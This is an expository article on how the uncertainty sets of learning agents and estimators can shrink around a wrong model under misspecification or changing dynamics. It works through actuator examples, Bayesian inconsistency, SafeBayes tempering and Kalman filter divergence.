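# Uncertainty sets that shrink and exclude the truth: misspecified models and changing dynamics

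## How an agent's uncertainty set shrinks, and what the shrinking assumes

An uncertainty set is the collection of models that a learning agent still treats as possible. The agent, which might be a program that places advertisements or a controller that flies a drone, does not know exactly how its surroundings respond to its actions. It therefore keeps many candidate models, picks actions that do well across all of them, and removes candidates as data make them implausible. Statisticians, control engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) all use versions of this method. In robust reinforcement learning, the set is usually called an "ambiguity set". The method is sound if the set initially contains the true model and that model does not change while the agent learns. If either condition fails, the set can become small yet exclude the true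 model, and the agent then acts confidently on a wrong one.

### Acting on a set of models

Suppose an agent controls an actuator, such as a motor that opens a valve. The agent sends a command u, measures the response y, and models the response as y = θu plus noise, where θ is an unknown gain. Each model is a value of θ, and an uncertainty set is an interval of these values. The true gain is 1, but the agent initially knows only that θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

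Suppose also that a response above 1.2 would damage the valve. Ignoring noise, the largest command that is safe for every gain in the interval is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so the valve opens to 0.8 when it could have safely opened to 1.2. Once the interval has narrowed to 0.98–1.02, the agent can send about 1.18. This is an example of robust planning, in which the agent chooses the action whose worst result over the set is best, while respecting each safety limit under every model in the set.

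Optimistic planning uses the other end of the interval. Suppose the agent wants a strong response and can choose between this actuator, whose gain it has narrowed to 0.98–1.02, and a second one it has hardly tried, whose gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. An optimistic agent picks the second because it might be much better, and if it isn't, the agent soon finds out.

Such learning is usually evaluated by regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the expected reward of the agent's choices, summed over all rounds. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example where acting on the best estimate alone does badly. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. An agent tries each once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward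 so far. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its single trial. The agent then never tries it again, and its regret grows by 1/4 in every later round.

Optimism avoids the trap. Suppose that each option has an interval containing its true mean reward, and the agent takes the option with the highest upper end. The best option's true mean is no higher than its own upper end, which is no higher than the chosen option's upper end. The chosen option's true mean is no lower than its own lower end, so the regret of the round is at most the width of the chosen option's interval. Each interval's width falls as one over the square root of the number of times its option has been tried. With A options and T rounds, total regret therefore grows roughly as √(AT), ignoring logarithms, while the stuck agent's regret grows as T. This argument requires the intervals to contain the true means,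 a property that statisticians call coverage.

Many problems unfold over several steps, and the standard description of these is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone. A policy assigns an action to every state, and its value is the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the agent does not know the transition probabilities, it can plan against a set of them. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, compare the result to a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversarial nature picks the worst probabilities p that the set 𝒫 allows:

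$$\hat v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \left( r_{s,a} + \gamma\, p^\top \hat v \right)$$

If the true probabilities are in the set, the policy's real value cannot fall below this worst-case value, which is the minimum over the whole set.

### Three kinds of set

One kind needs only a hard bound on the noise. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, study linear systems whose next state is $x_{t+1} = \theta z_t + w_t$, where $z_t$ stacks the current state and command and the disturbance $w_t$ never leaves a bounded set $\mathbb{W}$. The consistent parameter set is everything that could have produced the data:

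$$\Theta_T = \bigcap_{t=0}^{T-1} \{\theta : x_{t+1} - \theta z_t \in \mathbb{W}\}$$

For the actuator with u = 1 and noise between −W and W, each reading y rules out all gains outside y ± W. After n readings, the remaining gains run from the highest reading minus W to the lowest reading plus W. The width of this interval is 2W minus the spread of the readings. If the noise is uniform, the expected spread is 2W(n − 1)/(n + 1), so the expected width is 4W/(n + 1).

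A confidence set from least squares starts from a point estimate. With u = 1 the estimate of θ is the average reading. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the 95% interval reaches 1.96 × 0.1/√n = 0.196/√n to either side: about 0.02 after 100 observations and 0.002 after 10,000. With several unknown parameters the interval becomes an ellipsoid. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, derived the version that most later work builds on. Their setting is the linear bandit, where the agent repeatedly picks an action vector X and receives a reward equal to the inner product of X and θ, plus noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ satisfies

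$$\|\hat\theta_t - \theta\|_{V_t} \le R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\kappa I)^{1/2}}} + \sqrt{\kappa}\,S, \qquad V_t = \kappa I + \sum_{s \le t} X_s X_s^\top$$

at every time t at once. Here R is the assumed noise level, S a bound on the length of θ, and κ a small regularisation constant. The left side measures distance more strictly in directions that the agent has tried often. The textbook interval is valid only for a number of observations fixed in advance, whereas an agent that looks at its data after every step needs the stronger promise, a confidence sequence. The price is moderate. For the actuator, with κ = 0.01, S = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives half-widths of about 0.059 and 0.006 where the textbook interval has 0.02 and 0.002.

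To build a Bayesian credible set, the agent starts with a prior probability for each candidate model. After every observation, it multiplies each model's probability by the likelihood of that observation under the model, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A 95% credible set holds 95% of the resulting posterior probability. For the actuator with Gaussian noise and a flat prior, this set is the same as the textbook confidence interval, average ± 0.196/√n, but its meaning differs. As Petrik and Russell note, the confidence statement treats the model as fixed and the dataset as random, while the Bayesian statement takes the dataset as given and treats the model as random.

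How fast the sets shrink depends on what the agent can assume about the noise. Uniform noise with standard deviation 0.1 has a bound of W ≈ 0.173. After 100 readings, the interval consistent with that bound has an expected width of 0.007, while the full least-squares interval has a width of 0.039. After 10,000 readings, the widths are 0.00007 and 0.004. The consistent interval shrinks roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of readings. Li and colleagues proved that this rate also holds for linear dynamical systems under several common noise distributions, though their bound worsens faster than the least-squares bound as the number of states and inputs grows.

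The set shrinks that fast only if the noise comes close to the assumed bound. If the agent cautiously assumes W + s instead of W, the actuator's interval never gets narrower than 2s, however long the agent collects data. Xu and Li (2024) make the same point about general systems in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, where the set may fail to converge if the outer bound is loose. A set built with a loose bound still contains the truth, but one built with a bound that is too tight may not.

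### Why agents tighten the set

A wide uncertainty set is safe but makes the agent's plans overly cautious. Petrik and Russell illustrate standard sets with a problem that has three states and one action, in which the agent has seen ten transitions out of one state. Their formula for a 90% set, built from a general-purpose bound called Hoeffding's inequality, gives a radius of about 1.05. Two probability distributions can be at most 2 apart on this scale, so a planner that guards against everything in the set gets very little out of its ten observations.

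In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, Choi and Li (2025) simulate an uncrewed aircraft that moves among 12 locations, each hiding one of three types of threat, and chooses among four ways of sensing. The aircraft earns reward for gathering information and loses reward when a threat exposes it. Choi and Li compared three planners over 100 runs of up to 2,000 steps. The first planned for the worst of all three threat types throughout and averaged a total reward of 191. The second acted on the single most probable type at each location. It gathered the most information but suffered 241 exposures per run and finished at −7,782. The third planned for the worst case over a credible set, dropping types as their posterior probability fell, and reached 9,861 with 39 exposures. It also needed about a third less computing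 time per step than the first planner because it had fewer models to check. Choi and Li drew every simulated threat from the same three types the planners considered, so the experiment shows the benefit of shrinking only when the truth is in the set.

An optimistic agent with a wide set keeps trying options that it could already have ruled out. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared their algorithm with an earlier optimistic method that used larger confidence sets, running both on a two-dimensional bandit for 10,000 rounds. They report an order-of-magnitude improvement and attribute it to the smaller sets. Caution can also slow learning. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, argue that robustness is most valuable early on, when data are scarce, and that an agent that stays equally conservative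 later may never explore enough to find the best policy. Their agent plans on a chosen quantile of the posterior, low for pessimism and high for optimism, and they show that the effect of this choice fades as 1/√N with N data points.

An agent can shrink its uncertainty set faster by choosing informative actions. In *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020) simulated a controller that steers a system with two unknown parameters while ruling out parameter values that don't fit its data. A version that learned only from the data produced by ordinary control scored 6.04, where lower is better. It barely used one of its inputs, so it learned little about what that input did. Versions that considered the predicted shrinkage when choosing inputs scored 4.49 and 4.21.

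An agent can also shrink its uncertainty set by assuming more structure. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) reports that when the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process depend on shared parameters, using that structure gives better policies and stronger certified guarantees from the same data. The gain is real if the real system has that structure, but each added restriction narrows the class of models and makes it easier for the system to fall outside it.

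### The two assumptions, and a width that does not test them

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true model is in the class the agent started from and that it does not change. In the slides for their 2011 paper, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assume that reward is linear in the action and that the weights are "unknown but fixed". Parsi and colleagues assume that θ is constant and that the initial set contains it. They then prove by induction that the set always contains θ, because the noise never exceeds its bound and so no cut can remove θ. Foster and Rakhlin assume that each option's rewards come from one fixed model, and they list nonstationary environments among the topics they leave out. The class also includes a description of the noise, so an actuator with exactly the right linear response but twice the assumed noise is outside it.

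An uncertainty set generally keeps shrinking even when its assumptions are violated. In the ellipsoid formula of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the size of the set depends on the actions taken, the assumed noise level, the bound S, the constant κ and the confidence level. The observed rewards affect the set's centre but not its size. For the actuator, 10,000 readings at u = 1 give a half-width of about 0.006 whether they come from a healthy motor, one whose response is nothing like linear, or a disconnected sensor. An agent that estimates the noise level from its own errors does a little better, since a bad fit inflates the estimate. But if the estimate settles at twice the right value, the interval is twice as wide and still shrinks towards zero as 1/√n.

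Consistent sets do respond to the readings, but the response can mislead. The interval's width is 2W minus the spread of the readings, so readings that scatter more than the model predicts make the interval narrower. Until the interval becomes empty, the agent can mistake this bad fit for precise knowledge. If the agent assumes W = 0.173 but the noise is uniform up to 0.2, ten readings with a typical spread leave an interval about 0.02 wide, where the correct bound would leave about 0.07. The true gain is still inside only if all ten errors stayed within the assumed bound, and the chance of that is 24%.

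A credible set can shrink even when every candidate on the list explains the data badly, because posterior probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, so whatever one candidate loses the others gain. Choi and Li's update rule also makes every removal permanent. It always keeps the most probable threat type, and keeps only that type once its probability passes a threshold. Choi and Li warn that the resulting policy can be biased if the set shrinks to the wrong type. Their performance guarantee holds with probability 1 − δₜ, where δₜ is the chance that at least one location's set has lost its true type by time t. The planner can estimate δₜ only from its posterior, which gives zero probability to any threat that was never on the list.

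## How a set closes around a wrong model

Suppose the actuator in the earlier example is nonlinear. Its response to a command u is u + 0.3u² plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, but the agent still models the response as θu plus noise, so no value of θ is right. The agent collects 1,000 observations, half at u = 1, where the average response is 1.3, and half at u = 2, where it is 3.2.

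Least squares picks the θ with the smallest sum of squared errors. As the noise averages out, the estimate tends to

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum u\,y}{\sum u^2} \;\to\; \frac{1 \times 1.3 + 2 \times 3.2}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.54$$

The 95% interval has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.1/√(Σu²), which is about 0.004 here because Σu² is 2,500. At u = 1 the agent predicts 1.54 and the actuator gives 1.3, an error of 0.24, or about 60 half-widths. At u = 2 the agent predicts 3.08 and the actuator gives 3.2. After 100,000 observations, the half-width has shrunk to 0.0004 but the errors are unchanged.

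The value 1.54 is the best-fitting wrong model, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter. The interval closes around it however badly it fits, and estimating the noise level from the errors would only double the half-width, to 0.008. (With a hard bound on the noise, the agent might eventually find that no θ fits both commands, but least squares always returns an answer.)

### The agent's commands select the wrong model

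For any mix of commands, the estimate tends to 1 plus 0.3 times the average of u³ divided by the average of u². It tends to 1.3 if the agent always sends u = 1, and to 1.6 if it always sends u = 2. After 1,000 observations, two agents with identical actuators, one always sending u = 1 and the other u = 2, would have intervals of 1.300 ± 0.006 and 1.600 ± 0.003. Each agent predicts its own actuator's responses almost perfectly, and neither has data that could show that the model is wrong. If the response were θu, both agents would converge on the same θ.

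An agent that acts on its estimate also influences what it learns next, as happens in linear bandits. Suppose the agent has to produce a response of 1.3 and settles at u = 1 with an estimate of 1.3. When the target changes to 3.2, the agent sends u = 3.2/1.3 ≈ 2.46 and expects a response within about 0.015 of the target, but it gets 4.28. The model was accurate at u = 1, the only command the agent had used, and the narrow interval made it look equally accurate at other commands.

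### What the posterior converges to

A Bayesian agent usually ends up in the same place. The relevant measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the truth P* beats a model P_θ when the score is the log of the probability given to each observation:

$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\!\left[\log p^*(y) - \log p_\theta(y)\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Each observation multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of their likelihoods, so over n observations the log of the odds grows roughly as n times the difference between the candidates' divergences from the truth. If one candidate is even slightly further from the truth than the other, the odds in its favor shrink exponentially.

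For Gaussian noise of known size, the divergence is the mean squared misfit divided by 2σ², so 1.54 is again the best candidate, with a divergence of 1.8 per observation against 1.8125 for 1.55. Both are terrible models. Over 1,000 observations, the likelihood of the true model would exceed that of either by a factor of around e¹⁸⁰⁰, but the true model is not among the candidates. If the noise averages out exactly, the difference of 0.0125 makes 1.54 about 270,000 times as probable as 1.55 over those 1,000 observations.

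The posterior can become just as certain when the candidate models are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of an agent that considers only two models of a coin, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 80%. The coin is fair, so neither model is closer to the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% model by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven in 37% of runs of 100 tosses.

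Even an agent that accepts the best-fitting wrong model may get the width of its interval wrong. Wu and Martin (2020) explain why in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. In large samples, the posterior has a covariance of about V⁻¹/n, where V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The estimate varies from dataset to dataset with a covariance of about V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n, where Λ is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope. V and Λ are equal if the model is correct but generally differ if it is wrong, and coverage can then be arbitrarily far below the stated level. If the agent with the curved actuator chooses between u = 1 and u = 2 by tossing a coin, the estimate varies with the tosses as well as the noise, and the 95% interval contains 1.54 only about 72% of the time.

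Reports of coverage for wrong models should therefore specify what the intervals were meant to contain. In a study of Bayesian models that predict patients' outcomes, *Progression to the mean* (2026) counts how many 95% intervals contain the patient's true probability or, if the model is misspecified, the probability under the best-fitting wrong model. This is a fair test of the intervals' width, but an interval can pass it and still miss the patient's actual risk. With fixed commands, the actuator's interval would contain 1.54 in 95% of datasets, but its prediction for u = 1 would almost never contain 1.3.

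*Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2026) proves that coverage of a true value can fall to zero, because the posterior narrows faster than the error of its centre shrinks. Eventually the whole interval lies to one side of the truth, whether the agent asks for a 95% or a 99.9% interval.

### When the posterior misses even the best wrong model

In the cases so far, the posterior at least found the best-fitting wrong model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) report experiments with ordinary linear regression and no outliers in which the posterior failed to find it for a long time.

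Grünwald and van Ommen's agent predicts a number Y from up to 50 covariates. It considers 51 nested models, in which Y depends linearly on none of the covariates, the first one, the first two, and so on. All of them have standard priors and are homoskedastic, meaning that the noise has the same variance at every input. The real data are heteroskedastic, because a coin toss decides whether each data point is "easy", with Y and all covariates exactly zero, or ordinary, with Y equal to 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/20. The best-fitting model uses four covariates and has exactly the right coefficients, but it wrongly gives the noise a constant variance of 1/40, the average over both kinds of point. For comparison, Grünwald and van Ommen also generated data without easy points and with a constant noise variance of 1/40, so that the model was correct.

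Bayesian inference did very well with the correct model, but with the wrong one, the posterior moved to models with more and more covariates as data came in. The coefficients it favoured were far from the right ones. In the 2014 paper, the squared prediction error was about three times the best achievable until around 100 observations. The predictions were also overconfident, because the errors were larger than the posterior implied. Performance eventually recovered, but this took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 covariates instead of 50. Extra covariates did not cause this harm when the model was correct.

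The easy points cause the trouble because any single model in the class has to use one noise variance everywhere, which is too large for the easy points and too small for the others. The Bayesian prediction averages over many models. When all the covariates are zero, the slopes don't matter, so the predictions of models with very different slopes agree and the average is sharp. At other inputs their predictions differ, and the average is more spread out. The average therefore behaves like a model whose noise depends on the input, and it beats the best single model on log probability. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. By about 90 observations, the lead was so large that it would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰ if the model and prior had been right. Bayes' rule favors high log probability, so it keeps weight on large models whose individual predictions of Y are poor.

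Some theorems guarantee convergence to the best-fitting wrong model, but they need stronger conditions than those for correct models. One of the weakest such conditions, due to De Blasi and Walker in 2013, is that a finite number of balls can cover the model class however small the balls are, measured in Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Grünwald and van Ommen take this to hold for 50 or 100 covariates, so the theorem implies that the posterior eventually recovers but does not show when. With no limit on the number of covariates, the condition fails, and they suspect that the posterior would never recover, though experiments on finite classes cannot prove that.

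A proof does exist for a related problem. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2004) consider an agent that chooses among infinitely many classifiers, each of which assigns one of two labels to an input. One classifier is wrong on 20% of examples. All the others are wrong on, say, 35%. They are right on every easy example, but on the hard ones, which make up 70% of the total, each does no better than an independent coin toss. The agent's model assumes that a classifier's error rate is the same for every input.

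After m examples, any given bad classifier has a chance of about 2^(−0.7m) of having been right every time, so the agent can expect to find one with a perfect record among the first 2^(0.7m). The prior falls slowly down the list, so this lucky classifier loses about 0.7m bits to its prior probability. The good classifier loses almost nothing to its prior, but its errors on 20% of the examples reduce its likelihood by about 0.722m bits. The lucky classifier therefore has the higher posterior probability, by a margin that grows with m. More data will reveal its errors, but by then another classifier further down the list will have a perfect record. The agent's error rate stays near 35% or higher forever, and with other settings the gap between its error rate and the good classifier's can approach 16 percentage points. Grünwald and Langford also prove that a different rule, which minimises an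 upper bound on the error rate, finds the good classifier from the same prior and data.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen", and anyone who plotted the data would notice that half the points are identical. The effect is weaker but still present when the easy points have a little noise. One alternative prior prevented the failure until they raised the share of easy points. They also cite De Heide (2016), where their repair clearly outperformed standard Bayesian inference on several real datasets. This suggests that the problem also occurs outside constructed examples, though it does not show that it is common.

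### Raising the likelihood to a power

The repair is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior, also known as a generalised or fractional posterior, raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)^{\eta}$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. In the actuator example with a flat prior, n observations count as ηn, so η = 1/4 makes the interval twice as wide.

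Grünwald and van Ommen explain why a small enough power restores convergence. Let θ̃ be the best-fitting wrong model, and consider a new class whose members are

$$p^{(\eta)}_\theta(x, y) = p^*(x, y)\left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\tilde\theta}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

For θ = θ̃ the fraction is 1, so that member is the true distribution and the new class is correctly specified. If η is small enough, no member's total probability exceeds 1, and standard Bayesian inference on the new class is legitimate. Writing this class down requires knowing p*, but computing the posterior does not, because the factors that involve p* and θ̃ are the same for every candidate and cancel, leaving exactly the tempered posterior. However, convergence slows by a factor of roughly 1/η.

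How small η has to be depends on the unknown truth, so SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, learns it from the data. The algorithm tries a range of values for η, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the observations so far, and scores that posterior on the next observation. It then chooses the value with the best total score. The standard Bayesian score would average the models' predictions and then take the log, which would reward hypercompression and lead to an η near 1. SafeBayes takes the log for each model first and then averages, so a posterior scores well only if most of its weight is on models that predict well individually.

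In the regression experiment, SafeBayes typically chose a power of about 0.4 and quickly found the right four covariates. It needed about twice as many observations as with the correct model, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference.

Tempering cannot help the agent with the curved actuator, because it widens the interval but leaves its centre at 1.54. The interval would reach 1.3 after 1,000 observations only if η were about 0.00027, which would make the whole dataset count for about a quarter of one observation.

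Wu and Martin found the same limit in simulations. They wanted to estimate a threshold, the improvement in a diagnostic score at which half of patients report feeling better. They fitted a logistic curve to data from a curve of a different shape, and tried several rules for choosing η. These included one that left η at almost exactly 1, SafeBayes, and a calibration method that Syring and Martin published in 2019. The calibration method draws many new datasets from the observed one and adjusts η until 95% of the resulting intervals contain the original estimate. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true threshold in the most severely misspecified case.

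| Posterior and rule for η | 100 patients | 200 patients | 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, η close to 1 | 73% | 50% | 23% |
| Logistic model, SafeBayes | 75% | 56% | 29% |
| Logistic model, calibration | 74% | 53% | 24% |
| Misclassification loss, SafeBayes | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| Misclassification loss, calibration | 97% | 96% | 96% |

With the logistic model, the estimates ended up about 0.5 from the true threshold however η was chosen, while the intervals kept shrinking. In the last two rows, Wu and Martin dropped the logistic model and looked directly for the cutoff that misclassifies the fewest patients, replacing the likelihood with a penalty for each misclassified patient. Calibration then gave good coverage, with intervals nearly three times as long as the logistic model's at 400 patients. SafeBayes did not give good coverage, but its designers built it to predict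 well and never promised coverage. When the best-fitting wrong model had the right coefficients and misdescribed only the noise, calibration kept coverage at 94% or more in nearly every setting, although no proof guarantees this.

The supplement to Grünwald and van Ommen's paper lists other limits. No power helps if the prior puts too little probability near the best-fitting model, or if that model is wrong for the task, as when the agent needs the median of a skewed quantity and its Gaussian model converges to the mean. The existing proof for SafeBayes assumes a bound on the ratio of the probabilities that any two candidates give an observation, and Gaussian regression has no such bound. The power SafeBayes chooses can also depend on the order of the data. It is an open problem, according to the supplement, whether credible sets around the best-fitting wrong model have any general meaning.

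Recent work on coverage mostly corrects the width of uncertainty sets without moving their centre. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) adjusts the posterior variance for sampling variability that a misspecified outcome model leaves out. *Bayesian change-plane regression* (2026) points to two general remedies: rescaling the posterior to the covariance V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n, and averaging the posteriors from many resampled datasets. *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tests recalibrated 90% prediction intervals in a regression that omits a relevant variable. Recalibration restored coverage when the missing variable had a coefficient of 1 but fell short when the coefficient was 3, largely because the model gave so little probability to the region where the observations fell that the computation ran out of numerical precision.

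The supplement also suggests treating a SafeBayes power well below 1 as a warning that the model cannot be right as it stands. But a power near 1 does not show that the model is right. In the threshold experiment with 400 patients, SafeBayes chose an average power of 0.89, close to what it would choose with a correct model, yet 71% of its intervals missed the true value.

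## How a set is left behind when the dynamics change

An agent can have a correct model class and still become confidently wrong if the true parameter changes while it learns. Suppose the actuator's response really is θu plus the same noise as before, and the agent always sends u = 1. The agent estimates θ by averaging all its readings, so old readings count as much as new ones.

### A jump

For 1,000 steps the true gain is 1, and the agent's 95% interval narrows to 1 ± 0.006. Then a technician replaces the motor and the gain becomes 2. Ignoring noise, the estimate after m more readings is

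$$\hat\theta = \frac{1000 \times 1 + m \times 2}{1000 + m} = 2 - \frac{1000}{1000 + m}$$

After 1,000 new readings, the estimate has only reached 1.5, although the new readings all cluster around 2. The half-width has shrunk to 0.004, so the true gain is more than 100 half-widths from the estimate.

The interval eventually reaches the true value, 2. With N readings in total, the error is 1000/N and the half-width is 0.196/√N, and the two are equal when N is about 26 million. It takes this long because the interval keeps narrowing as its centre moves towards 2. If the half-width had stayed at 0.006, the interval would have reached 2 after about 160,000 steps. Even at 26 million steps, noise leaves 2 outside the interval in about half of all runs, because the edge of a typical interval has only just reached it.

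The more readings an agent has from before a jump, the longer its interval takes to reach the new value. With n₀ earlier readings and a jump of size Δ, it takes about (n₀Δ/0.196)² steps. For Δ = 1, that is about 260,000 steps with 100 earlier readings and 2.6 billion with 10,000.

The confidence sequence of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is wider, but with the constants used earlier it would still need about 2 million steps. Estimating the noise from the errors doesn't help much either. It widens the interval to ±0.022 after the first 1,000 new readings, when the error is 0.5, and makes almost no difference to the recovery time. (An agent with a hard noise bound of 0.173 would do better here, because no single gain could produce readings near both 1 and 2, and its set would be empty.)

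Optimistic agents have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) point out that standard optimistic algorithms deteriorate quickly in a changing environment because they use their whole history. Suppose an option has averaged 0.8 over 1,000 trials when its mean reward drops to 0.2, and the agent knows that the alternative has a mean reward of 0.5. The old option's average stays above 0.5 for another 1,000 trials, so the agent keeps choosing it. Each of these trials adds 0.3 to its dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy at each moment.

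### A drift

Now suppose the gain starts at 1 and rises by 0.0001 per step as the motor wears in. The gain takes 1,000 steps to move by one standard deviation of the noise, so no single reading reveals the drift. The average of n readings reflects the gain about halfway through the record, so it lags the current gain by half the total drift, or 0.00005n. The half-width shrinks as 0.196/√n, and the lag exceeds it after about 250 steps, when both are about 0.012.

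From then on, the true gain moves further outside the interval. After 1,000 steps, it is 8 half-widths from the estimate. After 10,000 steps, the true gain is 2 and the interval is 1.5 ± 0.002. After a jump, the agent collects data from one fixed gain and can recover in principle, but under a steady drift the error grows without limit while the interval shrinks. Even at a tenth of the drift rate, the true gain leaves the interval after only about 1,150 steps.

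### The same failure in the Kalman filter

An agent can compute the average one reading at a time by moving the estimate 1/k of the way towards each new reading, where k is the number of readings so far. The 1,000th reading therefore moves the estimate only a thousandth of the way, even if the reading is far from the estimate. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes least squares with this shrinking weight as suited to systems whose parameters stay constant. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) attributes the method's slow response to the estimate's covariance, which can only decrease and may become arbitrarily small.

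Engineers have a standard tool for quantities that move. The Kalman filter tracks a state, such as a satellite's position, along with the variance of its own error. Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues (2017), in *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences*, give the general equations. For a single quantity x that the agent measures directly and expects to stay put on average, they reduce to

$$P^f_k = P_{k-1} + Q, \qquad K_k = \frac{P^f_k}{P^f_k + R}$$

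$$\hat x_k = \hat x_{k-1} + K_k\,(y_k - \hat x_{k-1}), \qquad P_k = (1 - K_k)\,P^f_k$$

R is the variance of the measurement noise, and Q, the process noise, is the variance of the change that the filter assumes between measurements. The first step adds Q to the old error variance to get the forecast variance P^f. The Kalman gain K then sets how far the estimate moves towards the new measurement y, and the last step reduces the variance. As with the confidence ellipsoid, the measured values affect the centre but not the width, so P falls by the same amount even if they are very far from the forecast.

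If the designer leaves out changes in the state, Q is zero and 1/P grows by 1/R with every measurement. With a flat prior, P = R/k and K = 1/k after k measurements, so the estimate is again the running average. With a positive Q, the variance stops falling once each measurement reduces it by as much as Q adds. For the actuator, R is 0.01. Setting Q to 0.000001 allows for random changes of about 0.001 per step and gives the following results.

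| | Q = 0 | Q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman gain after 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Half-width of 95% interval after 1,000 steps | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Steps until the interval reaches the truth after the jump | about 26 million | about 390 |
| Lag after 10,000 steps of drift | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The drawback of adding process noise is that the interval never gets narrower than ±0.02, even if the gain is constant. Process noise acts much like a forgetting factor, which gives old readings less weight.

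Anderson and Moore (1979), in *Computational Aspects*, define divergence as a filter's computed error covariance staying bounded while its actual error becomes much larger or grows without limit. In their example, the filter treats the state as constant, but the state actually takes a random step at each time. The steps and the measurement noise both have variance 1. After k measurements, the computed error variance is 1/(k + 1), while the actual one grows in proportion to k. After 100 measurements, the computed standard deviation of the error is 0.1, but the actual one is about 5.8. Anderson and Moore say such a filter has "learned the wrong state" and is saturated with old data.

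They also show that the actual error variance cannot exceed the computed one if the only errors in the design are overestimates of the two noise variances and the initial variance. A steady drift breaks this condition because its changes do not average to zero. In the drift example, the interval from the filter with process noise contains the true gain about 91% of the time instead of 95%. If the drift kept accelerating, the lag would grow without limit. More generally, Fitzgerald (1971) showed in *Divergence of the Kalman filter* that a higher process noise may or may not cure divergence.

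Engineers ran into this problem early in the space programme. *Adaptive Filtering*, a report for NASA by Jazwinski and Bailie (1967), describes filters that tracked orbits with slightly inaccurate equations of motion. The inaccuracies mattered little while the filter was uncertain. But precise measurements quickly reduced the computed uncertainty until the inaccuracies did matter, and the gaps between predictions and measurements began to grow. Jazwinski and Bailie remark that the optimal filter often fails "in an almost optimal way". They also warn against estimating Q by Bayesian inference from all the data, because that estimate settles down too. Random noise doesn't exactly describe the errors in the equations, so the gaps eventually start growing again.

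### Divergence in weather and ocean forecasting

Every few hours, forecasters combine a short forecast with new observations, a process called data assimilation. Carrassi and colleagues describe a problem with about a billion state variables and ten million observations. A full covariance matrix would have around 10¹⁸ entries, so many centres run an ensemble Kalman filter instead. They start tens of forecasts from slightly different states and use the spread of the forecasts to measure uncertainty.

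Weather is chaotic, so small differences between forecasts grow, which restores some of the uncertainty that each round of observations removes. (When an agent estimates a constant parameter, Q is zero and the forecast step leaves the variance unchanged.) If the differences between forecasts grow too slowly to offset the reductions, the spread keeps falling until new observations have almost no influence. Carrassi and colleagues note that this is harmless as long as the actual error falls too. It becomes harmful when the forecast model has errors that the filter leaves out.

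Small ensembles are another cause. In a sample of 20 forecasts, two unrelated quantities have a typical correlation of about 0.23 by chance. The filter treats this correlation as real, so a measurement in one place also reduces the computed uncertainty in an unrelated place. If the measurement is as uncertain as the forecast, the reduction averages nearly 3% per measurement, and forecasters assimilate millions of them. Carrassi and colleagues write that without countermeasures, divergence of these filters in large geophysical systems is "almost systematic". The usual countermeasures are inflating the covariance and ignoring correlations between distant places. Another failure of ensemble filters is that their estimates can grow to the largest number the computer can hold while the real system stays bounded. Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015), in *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter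 with adaptive covariance inflation*, call this catastrophic filter divergence.

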